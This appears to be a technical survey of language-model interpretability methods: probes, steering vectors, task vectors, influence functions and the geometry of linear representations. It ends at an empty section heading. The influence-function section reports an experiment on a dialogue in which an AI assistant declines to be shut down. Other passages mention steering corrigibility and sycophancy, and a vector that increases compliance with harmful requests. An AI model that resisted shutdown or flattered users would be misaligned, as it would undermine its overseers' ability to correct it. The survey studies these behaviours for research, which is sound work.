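# Combining probes, representation engineering, task vectors and influence functions into one account of language-model internals

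## What each method measures or changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. No person chose the weights, and inspecting them one at a time explains little, so researchers have developed indirect methods for finding out how a model gets from input to output.

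Linear probes test whether information is present in the numbers a model computes while it runs. Representation engineering and steering-vector methods look for directions in those numbers that stand for a concept such as honesty, then shift the numbers along them. A task vector represents a whole task, such as translating into French, as a single list of numbers. Influence functions estimate which training examples contributed to a given behaviour. All of these methods apply to the same networks, but most papers use only one. The papers that gave most of the methods their present form date from 2022 and 2023. Their definitions are still in use, but their measurements are dated because they come from models such as GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 2, which are now several generations old.

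### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, has 28 layers, and the largest Llama 2 has 80. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation.

Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block consists of attention heads working in parallel (16 per layer in GPT-J). For every token position, a head computes how much weight to give each position up to that point, and brings over a mix of information in those proportions. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. The feed-forward block transforms each position on its own. Neither block overwrites what was there before. Each adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. Todd, Li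 and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ the output of the feed-forward block and $a_{\ell j}$ the output of head $j$. (Real models also rescale the vectors along the way, a step that most analyses leave out.) Because everything is a sum, a researcher can single out what one head contributed. A researcher can also add a vector from outside, and the later layers will process it just as if a block had produced it.

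After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix, which gives one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_L)$$

The logit lens applies the model's last step, multiplication by the final matrix, to an activation from a middle layer. This produces a ranked list of tokens and requires no training. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), credits the technique to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. The list is easy to read but often noisy, because the middle layers do not have to produce vectors that suit the final matrix.

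A sparse autoencoder gives a different kind of reading. The single coordinates of an activation rarely stand for one thing each. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to undo the overlap. It converts an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $a$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds $x$ as a sum of learned directions weighted by those entries. As Zhang and colleagues set it out, training minimises

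$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a\rVert_1$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation and the second term penalises using many directions at once. The result is a dictionary of directions, or features, together with the strength of each in any given activation. Nobody names a concept beforehand, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each direction stands for.

### Directions from labelled and contrasting text

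The other methods for finding concept directions start from a concept that the researcher has already chosen. For a linear probe, the ingredients are activations from one layer and a label for each, for instance "true" or "false" for a set of statements. Training finds a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$P(\text{label}=1) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

fits the labels as well as possible, with $\sigma$ squeezing any number into the range from 0 to 1. Out come an accuracy on held-out examples and the probe direction $w$. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, trace the technique to work by Guillaume Alain in 2016. High accuracy means that a linear rule can recover the label from the activation. It does not mean that the later layers make any use of it, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommend following a probe with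 an experiment that alters the activation and watches the output.

The mean difference needs no training at all. One averages the activations on examples with the concept, averages those on examples without it, and subtracts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used the smallest possible version, one pair of prompts such as "love" and "hate", and added the difference to the residual stream during other runs of the model. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds, on the grounds that one pair gives a noisy vector which works for some behaviours and prompts and not for others. Their pairs are multiple-choice questions, identical except for the answer letter at the end: one letter matches the behaviour, the other its opposite. With $a_L$ for the activation at layer $L$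 on that letter, the vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\left[a_L(\text{prompt},\text{positive}) - a_L(\text{prompt},\text{negative})\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs. At run time the model adds $\alpha v$ to its residual stream at every position after the user's prompt, with a positive multiplier $\alpha$ to strengthen the behaviour and a negative one to weaken it. A vector in this use is a steering vector.

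The size of the effect varied a good deal between behaviours. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave to the answer matching the behaviour. For corrigibility, roughly the willingness to accept changes from one's developers, this was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, it was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added, which is slightly the wrong way, and 0.56 with it subtracted. Larger multipliers made free text worse. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the formula applies the same shift however much of the behaviour the model already shows, so the multiplier alone does not determine how much of it the model shows after steering.

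Representation engineering covers both finding and using such directions. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, divide it into reading and control. For reading, they put a stimulus into a template that draws the model's attention to the concept ("Consider the amount of honesty in the following") and record the activation at the last token. They repeat this for 5 to 128 stimuli and take the differences between pairs of activations. They then use principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This first principal component is the reading vector $v$, and the dot product $h \cdot v$ is the score of a new activation $h$. For processes such as lying, they flip the sign of every other difference before the analysis. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average of its inputs first, so if the differences all pointed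 the same way, it would remove the part they share.

Zou and colleagues call the procedure unsupervised because finding the direction takes no labels. They still used a few labelled examples to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction meant "true", since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, choosing answers by the reading vector raised the accuracy of the largest Llama 2 Chat model from 29.9% to between 65.9% and 69.8%. Prompting the same model to grade the truthfulness of each answer in words gave 59.2%, so much of the gain did not depend on access to the model's internals.

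The simplest way to control the model is to add the reading vector $v$ to the activation or subtract it. A second method adds or subtracts $v$ to match the sign of the activation's component along it, which amplifies that component, and a third removes the component. Zou and colleagues got stronger effects from a contrast vector, which they recompute for every input by running it under two opposed prompts. They also extended representation engineering to the weights by training small changes that permanently reproduce such a shift in activations.

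### Three objects under one name

The term "task vector" began with weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, took a pre-trained model with weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, fine-tuned it on a task (that is, trained it further on that task's data) to get $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, and subtracted:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

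A weight-space task vector is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the original model's. It has one entry per weight, so it can be added only to models of the same architecture. Adding it to the original model at full scale ($\lambda = 1$) gives back the fine-tuned one. One can also add the vectors of several tasks or subtract the vector of an unwanted task. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic text in its output from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8% and barely reduced the model's ability to predict ordinary text. A random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%.

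A year later, researchers applied the name "task vector" to activations. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the examples produce a single activation that is enough to specify the task. They ran the model on a prompt with examples and an irrelevant query ("Plum"), and stored the activation at the final arrow from a middle layer. They used an irrelevant query so that the activation would carry no information about the word they tested next. Then they ran the model on that new word and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the activation at the arrow with the stored one. Over 18 simple tasks, each with a one-token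 answer, the model kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy it had with the examples. With neither the examples nor the stored activation, it kept 10 to 20%.

This stored activation is the in-context task vector, and it can override the examples in a prompt. When the examples changed verbs into the past tense but Hendel and colleagues inserted the vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. They also applied the logit lens to the vectors. In a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the top ten tokens for the French-to-English vector included "English" and "equivalent", neither of which was in the prompt, along with less helpful ones such as "Mason" and "Santi". *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a stricter definition, counting a vector as formed only if inserting it comes close to the accuracy with examples and beats the accuracy without them. It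 is less clear how the model builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt.

Todd and colleagues define the function vector for a task $t$ as the sum $v_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in A}\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$. Here $A$ is a small set of attention heads that they select for their causal effect on the answer, and $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ over prompts that demonstrate the task.

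Hendel and colleagues note in a footnote that they took the name "task vector" from work on weights because they see a similar motivation. Both meanings were still in use in 2025. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) uses the term for weight differences, while the 2025 papers on in-context learning use it for activations. A weight-space task vector comes from training and changes the model for every input. An in-context task vector comes from running the model once and replaces one activation in one run. A function vector is built only from the chosen heads, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream without removing what was there.

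### Influence functions

An influence function connects a model's behaviour to the data that trained it. Suppose that one example $z$ had counted for slightly more during training. How would some quantity $f$, say the probability of a particular answer, have changed? The direct way to find out is to train the model again for every example, which nobody can afford. The influence function, a tool from the robust statistics of the 1970s that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimates the answer from the trained model alone. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give it as

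$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta^\star)$$

where $\theta^\star$ stands for the trained weights, $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ for the training loss on the example (how badly the model predicts it), and $H$ for the Hessian of the total loss.

The formula can be derived by starting at the end of ideal training, where the total loss is at a minimum and its gradient, the list of its slopes in every weight, is zero. Extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $z$ adds $\epsilon\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$ to the gradient, and the weights shift until the gradient is zero again. A small shift $\Delta$ changes the gradient of the original loss by about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, or curvatures. The two changes cancel when $H\Delta = -\epsilon\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$, so the weights shift by $\Delta = -\epsilon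 H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of $f$ gives the change in $f$, and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence. With a single weight, applying the inverse Hessian means dividing by the curvature. The same added slope therefore moves the weight a hundred times as far when the curvature is 0.1 as when it is 10, because at lower curvature the loss on the rest of the data rises more slowly as the weight moves.

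The meaning of an influence's sign depends on $f$. If $f$ is the loss on a test example, training examples with negative influence are helpful and those with positive influence are harmful, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. If $f$ is the probability of the right answer, the signs swap.

The formula is hard to apply to a real language model because training normally stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have zero or negative curvatures, so its inverse may not exist or may not be meaningful. Grosse and colleagues therefore use the Gauss-Newton Hessian, $G$, which never has negative curvatures. $G$ is computed from the Jacobian of the model's outputs with respect to its weights (a matrix of first derivatives) and the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. They then add a small constant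 $\lambda$, the damping term, to every curvature so that inverting the matrix never requires dividing by zero.

The other obstacle is the size of the matrix. With one row and one column per weight, it would have about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries for a model of 52 billion weights. An older method, LiSSA, uses iteration to avoid storing the matrix, but it often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues use an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC. It ignores interactions between weights in different layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight is the product of an incoming activation and a gradient at the layer's output. EK-FAC assumes that these two vary independently, so it can build the block from two much smaller matrices,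 one describing how the incoming activations vary together and the other how the output gradients do. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the full block would have about 67 million rows, while the two smaller matrices have 4,097 and 16,384.

The eigenvalue correction removes some of the error that the independence assumption introduces. EK-FAC keeps the principal axes implied by the two tables but re-estimates the curvature along each axis from sampled gradients. Inverting the matrix then only requires dividing by the curvature plus $\lambda$ along each axis. Researchers do this once for each behaviour of interest, then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient, so each candidate example requires one gradient computation.

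In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster, so they could apply it to models with up to 52 billion weights. One of their queries was a dialogue in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its human crew to stay. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages only shared phrases with the dialogue, such as "continue existing".

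Such a ranking may not show what retraining would do, since earlier studies found that influence functions for neural networks match actual retraining poorly. Grosse and colleagues accept this and describe their scores as approximating a more local effect, that of lowering the loss on one example while keeping the model's weights and its other outputs close to where they are. They checked their estimates against that effect, but did not check whether it captures what happens in training. They also left out the weights of the attention heads and searched only a fraction of the training text. Zhu and Cangelosi still list the fit between influence functions and deep networks as an open problem.

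### What the methods act on, and whether they intervene

Zhang and colleagues sort interpretability methods into those that locate something in a model and those that steer it. They use one formula, $\hat z = z + \alpha v$, for adding a vector $v$ to $z$, which can be either activations or weights. The table below keeps their division and also separates methods by whether they involve activations, weights or training data.

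| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Acts on | Reads or intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One activation | A ranking of tokens | Activations | Reads |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many unlabelled activations | A dictionary of directions and their strengths | Activations | Reads |
| Linear probe | Activations with labels | A classifier and its probe direction | Activations | Reads |
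| Mean difference | Activations with and without a concept | One direction | Activations | Reads |
| Contrastive activation addition | A mean difference and a multiplier | Changed behaviour | Activations | Intervenes, by adding |
| Reading vector | Differences between paired activations | One direction and a score for each new activation | Activations | Reads; the control operations intervene |
| In-context task vector | One activation from a prompt with examples | The task, done without examples | Activations | Intervenes, by replacing |
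| Function vector | Average outputs of selected heads | The task, done without examples | Activations | Intervenes, by adding |
| Weight-space task vector | Weights before and after fine-tuning | A model with new weights | Weights | Intervenes, by adding |
| Influence function | A trained model, a target quantity and training examples | One score per training example | Training data, by way of the weights | Reads |

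Influence functions fit the last column awkwardly because they calculate the effect of changing the training data without anyone making the change. The mean difference is awkward too, since it is a measurement until someone adds the vector to a running model, which makes it an intervention. Zou and colleagues warn that a direction that works well for reading a concept may fail to control it.

Suppose researchers use every method in the table to study sycophancy in one chat model. They have a probe that detects flattering answers, a steering vector that produces them, the weight changes from fine-tuning on flattery, and a ranking of the training documents that made a flattering answer more likely. Each result is a list of numbers about the same behaviour in the same network. Could someone with only one of these lists predict the others?

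## The view that all the methods find directions in one shared geometry

The linear representation hypothesis says that a model represents each concept by a direction in activation space, which suggests that the methods that work on activations could share one geometry. If so, linear probes, mean differences and sparse autoencoders are different ways of finding the same direction, and a steering vector moves activations along it. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became common after Elhage and colleagues stated the idea in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

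They also list a dozen studies that found such directions, all in models from 2024 or earlier. The concepts include film-review sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, the latitude and longitude of places in Llama 2, and sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet. In one study of a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62 to 75% accurate at detecting whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99% accurate at detecting whether the stone was "mine" or "yours".

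These successes do not show how a direction found by one method relates to one found by another. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the most detailed account of this relationship.

### From word pairs to a probe and a steering vector

Park, Choe and Veitch analyse the model's last step, the softmax over token scores. With $\lambda(x)$ for the final activation in context $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ for token $y$'s vector in the unembedding matrix, it reads

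$$P(y\mid x) \propto \exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)).$$

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" treats a concept as anything about the output that can change on its own. Each concept is defined by counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that concept. For male⇒female, the pairs include "king" and "queen", and "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable.

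Suppose that the differences $\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman})-\gamma(\text{man})$, and those for all the other pairs, point the same way. That shared direction, $\bar\gamma_W$, is the concept's unembedding direction. When we compare the probabilities of "queen" and "king", the softmax's normalising term cancels:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\left[\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\right] = \alpha\,\lambda(x)\cdot\bar\gamma_W$$

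Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that depends on the pair. The right-hand side is the score a linear probe computes, so the unembedding direction is a probe direction that needs no training. A trained probe can have a different direction because it picks up correlations in its training data. If the French texts in that data were mostly about men, a probe for gender would partly learn to detect French.

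The embedding direction, $\bar\lambda_W$, comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". The two contexts should differ in the odds of male and female words but agree on every separable concept. By the equation above, adding a vector to $\lambda$ changes a concept's log odds in proportion to the dot product of that vector with the concept's unembedding direction. The embedding direction therefore has to satisfy

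$$\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W>0 \quad\text{and}\quad \bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z=0$$

for every concept $Z$ separable from $W$. It is an ideal steering vector, since adding it raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves the odds of "King" over "king" alone.

Nothing so far requires the two directions to be equal. Multiplying all token vectors by an invertible matrix $A$ and all activations by its inverse transpose, $A^{-\top}$, changes the angles between token vectors but no outputs, so training cannot have determined those angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state more generally that a probe direction assigns a number to each activation, whereas a steering vector is a displacement from one activation to another. The two therefore transform differently when the coordinates change. They prove that no conversion between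 the two works in every coordinate system unless one first chooses an inner product, which defines length and angle.

Park and colleagues choose one under which separable concepts are perpendicular, and they call it the causal inner product. If $M$ is its matrix, then $\bar\gamma_W^\top M\bar\gamma_Z=0$ for separable concepts, and the vector $M\bar\gamma_W$ meets both conditions for a steering direction. To find $M$, they assume that separable concepts are independent across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Learning that a random word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Several matrices fit this assumption, and they use the simplest, the inverse covariance of the token vectors, without claiming a principle that singles it out. The conversion is then

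$$\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_W.$$

In a two-dimensional example of the conversion, suppose the token vectors have covariance diag(4, 1), so their variance is four times as large along the first axis as along the second, and the probe direction is (2, 1). Dividing each coordinate by its variance gives the steering direction (0.5, 1). The cosine between the two directions is 2/(2.236 × 1.118) = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. Suppose a second, separable concept has probe direction (2, −1). Adding (0.5, 1) to an activation raises the first concept's score by 2 and leaves the second's unchanged. Adding the unconverted probe direction raises the first score by 5 but has the unwanted side effect of raising the second by 3.

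So the view predicts that the probe direction and the steering vector are related but not identical, and how close they are depends on the covariance of the token vectors. If token vectors varied equally in all directions, the two would point the same way. With covariance diag(100, 1) and probe direction (10, 1), their cosine would be only 0.2. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence against the view unless someone has applied the conversion first.

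### How well the conversion worked

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They computed each concept's direction leaving out one word pair at a time, then checked whether the omitted pair lined up with it. For 26 concepts, the omitted pairs lined up much better than random word pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

They also converted unembedding directions into steering vectors. As they increased the multiplier, the most likely next word after "Long live the" changed from "king" to "queen". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "woman" overtook "king", but "queen" never came first. Across the contexts they tested, the gender vector changed the odds of "queen" against "king" and barely affected capitalisation.

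Most separable concepts are also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but this is weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Lee and colleagues explain that random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular, and that rescaling by the covariance can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular. The same objection applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which treats near-zero values of the causal inner product as a sign that concepts are separable across languages. In Llama 2, even ordinary angles showed much the same pattern, but in Gemma-2B the causal inner product showed it and ordinary angles did not.

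The theory also covers only the last layer, while researchers usually steer in the middle layers. Park and colleagues leave out the model's weights, so their conversion does not connect concept directions to weight-space task vectors or influence functions.

### Concepts that no word pair captures

No pair of single words differs only in truthfulness. Even "king" and "queen" are ambiguous, since they also differ in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, therefore use contrasting prompts. They take the difference $d_i$ between the activations for each pair of prompts and scale it to length one. They then assume that the scaled differences scatter around the concept's true direction $\mu$ according to a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart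 of a bell curve on a sphere. Its density is proportional to $e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot x}$, where $\kappa$ sets how tightly the points cluster. The log-likelihood of the data is then $\kappa\,\mu\cdot\sum_i x_i$ plus a constant, which is largest when $\mu$ points along the sum of the scaled differences. In activation space, the estimate is

$$\hat v \propto \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\lVert\Psi d_i\rVert}$$

where $\Psi$ is either the identity matrix or the square root of the token covariance.

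With the identity matrix, this is a mean difference that counts every pair equally. The other choice only changes how much each pair counts. A difference between activations is already a displacement, so it can be used for steering without conversion. This may help explain an earlier result, cited by Nguyen and Leng, in which mean differences steered truthfulness much better than probe directions did. Nguyen and Leng report that their own estimator monitors and steers Llama models better than earlier methods. The derivation assumes that the pairs scatter around one direction, so it cannot show that such a direction exists.

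Other concepts have no natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the theory to these concepts and estimates vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3.

### Why a transformer might need linear directions

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture forces concepts into linear form. They assume that the residual stream is additive, that attention heads and the unembedding matrix read from it through linear maps, and that the same weights apply at every position. If a feature occurs in more than one context and a linear map can read it out, then there is a vector $w$ such that $w\cdot h$ gives the feature's value for any activation $h$. Two activations with the same value can differ only in directions perpendicular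 to $w$. Everything relevant to the feature therefore lies in what they call an invariant subspace, which is the same in every context.

The proof is sound, but it assumes much of what it is meant to explain, because it covers only features that are linearly readable by definition. A feature that only the nonlinear feed-forward blocks use may not meet this definition.

Saurez and colleagues tested the role of the readout by training a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. In one run the model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. So a model with a nonlinear readout can develop linear structure but doesn't need it. This supports the argument for the last layer, but suggests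 that features read by the feed-forward blocks may take other forms.

Their theory also implies that the activation for the word "France" points along the France direction, which should then appear in the activation for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They compared class names with indirect descriptions in Llama 3 8B. On four datasets, the name was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 86 to 98% of attention heads. This is weaker than the theory's claim that the two point the same way.

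### Taking a steering vector apart

Steering vectors often have side effects. For example, a vector for happiness can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. If concepts are directions that can be added together, such a vector could be a sum of several of them, which researchers could separate.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, tried to do this. They match each activation from the positive examples with the most similar one from the negative examples and subtract. This is meant to cancel what the two tokens share and leave the difference in context. They then train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. Its decoder has no constant term, so it has to rebuild every difference as a sum of learned directions with non-negative weights. They call these directions basis vectors, although they need not be linearly independent.

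To interpret a basis vector, they add it to the model's activations while the model answers general questions, and another language model describes how the answers changed. They keep the vectors whose descriptions also fit new answers and do not duplicate one another.

The mean difference between unsafe and safe responses contained components related to refusing requests, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The change in behaviour is better evidence than the descriptions alone, which depend on the judgement of language models. The result supports the idea that directions add up, but it also makes the linear representation hypothesis harder to refute, because a researcher can attribute any side effect to a component that nobody has yet separated.

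### Curved representations

Some concepts do not fit on a line, such as the days of the week and the months, which researchers have found arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. If the months were placed like the hours on a clock face, the step from December to January would point right and the step from June to July would point left. A fixed "next month" vector that worked in December would therefore point backwards in June.

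Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether such shapes matter for behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer-28 activations over all questions with the same answer. They fitted one smooth curve, or manifold, through these averages and another to the model's output probabilities, then compared the distances between answers along each curve. The table shows how well two measures of distance in activation space correlate with distance along the output curve.

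| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the model's activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability moved through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. When they instead searched for activations that would produce the natural sequence of outputs, the path they found followed the activation curve.

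These results count against using one straight direction for concepts with many ordered values. They matter less for a concept with two values, such as male and female, because the straight and curved paths start and end at the same points and differ only in between. Yao and colleagues also point out that a circle fits in a plane, which is a two-dimensional linear subspace. One can keep the hypothesis by letting a concept occupy a plane instead of a line. Two probes can then find a day's position on the circle, but steering still has to follow the circle.

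*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption that concepts are straight directions but rejects the assumption that all separable concepts can be perpendicular. A space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so three independent concepts in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, whatever the inner product. If a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, as superposition implies, steering some concepts will also affect others.

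For a single input, the axis runs from the input's current representation to one that expresses the target concept fluently. It is the sum of several concepts' contributions, whose components perpendicular to the axis cancel. For example, a target contribution of (3, 1) and another concept's contribution of (2, −1) add up to (5, 0). A steering vector that leans slightly upward from this axis is closer to the target's direction, so it should work well. But if the target contributes (3, −1) and the other concept (2, 1), the sum is still (5, 0), and the same lean favours the other concept. Someone who knows only the sum can measure how far a steering vector leans from the axis, but cannot tell whether the lean will help.

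The name "cylindrical" refers to this axis and the favourable and unfavourable sectors around it. Gao and colleagues report the predicted structure across 100 concepts and several models and steering methods. If they are right, a concept direction can predict the average effect of steering but not its effect on every input. The hypothesis is hard to test on single inputs because an unfavourable sector that nobody can identify in advance could explain almost any failure.

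### Directions that hold locally

A short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so a direction can still be accurate near one activation. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, revise the earlier conversion along these lines. All three authors of the 2023 paper took part. They call adding a probe direction directly to an activation a "type mismatch", and replace the covariance over the whole vocabulary with the covariance under the model's current predictions:

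$$\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda]\,\Delta\lambda = \varepsilon\,\beta_W$$

Here $\beta_W$ is the probe direction, $\varepsilon$ is a small number and $\Delta\lambda$ is the step. The method recomputes the covariance after each step. In the earlier example, the probe direction (2, 1) gave the steering direction (0.5, 1) under covariance diag(4, 1). At another input, where the covariance is diag(1, 4), the same probe direction gives (2, 0.25). The cosine between the two steering directions is about 0.55.

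Dual steering provably reaches a chosen probe score with the least change to the model's output distribution, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The proof that it also best protects other concepts needs stronger assumptions about the probe and how the output probabilities factorise. When the model puts nearly all its probability on one next word, the covariance can be impossible to invert, so the method adds a small constant to it, much like the damping term in an influence function.

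They compared dual steering with adding the probe direction in Gemma-3-4B, a model from 2025. Both methods produced the target concept, but dual steering disturbed the other probabilities less. In a sentence where the next word could be "maintain" or "operate", dual steering moved probability to "maintains" and "operates", while adding the probe direction also raised unrelated words such as "to". Adding the direction often worked better when it was a mean difference between activations, which is expected because a mean difference is already a displacement. These tests again covered only the last layer.

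In a second case, from robotics, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lets the steering direction depend on the robot's current state, because the same change of movement can have different results from different positions. In a trained robot model, linear probing and steering were competitive with more flexible nonlinear methods.

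The local version fits more of the evidence, but it lets researchers predict less from any one vector. To turn a probe direction into a steering vector, they also need to know the activation at which they will use it.

### What would count against the view

The circles refute the strong version of the hypothesis, which holds that every feature is a single direction. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because one example is enough to confirm it. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a testable claim has to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the dataset. The definition matters because if researchers can redefine the concept after every failure, no result can refute the claim. In the Othello experiment, the probes for black and white stones seemed to count against linear directions until researchers tried "mine"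 and "yours" instead.

With those four things fixed, the causal inner product gives a testable prediction that the converted probe direction should steer the target concept and leave separable concepts mostly unchanged. It should do this clearly better than a random vector converted the same way, since the rescaling alone can produce perpendicular directions. If it fails to do so, the view is wrong for that concept and layer. A difference between the unconverted probe direction and the best steering vector would not settle whether the view is right. Very different vectors steering equally well would be stronger evidence against the view, because there would then be no single steering direction to predict.

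Concepts that the model demonstrably uses but that have no linear direction also count against the view. One candidate is the concept thing⇒part in Llama 2. Another is the relation between companies and their chief executives, for which a 2025 study found no linear representation in GPT-J or OLMo 7B. The study did find one for pairs that often occur together in text, such as countries and capitals, so linear directions may depend on how often the pair appears together in the training data.

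The local version needs a separate test. If directions follow a smooth geometry, similar inputs should have similar steering directions, and a direction measured at one input should also work at nearby inputs. If the best direction varied without pattern from one input to the next, there would be no shared geometry.

Some measurements are not evidence for or against a shared geometry. Yao and colleagues show that multiplying an attention head's query matrix by an invertible matrix, and its key matrix by the inverse transpose of that matrix, leaves every output unchanged. This can still change the angles between query vectors, so a high or low cosine between them reflects only the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

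## The view that prompts, steering vectors and weight updates produce the same change

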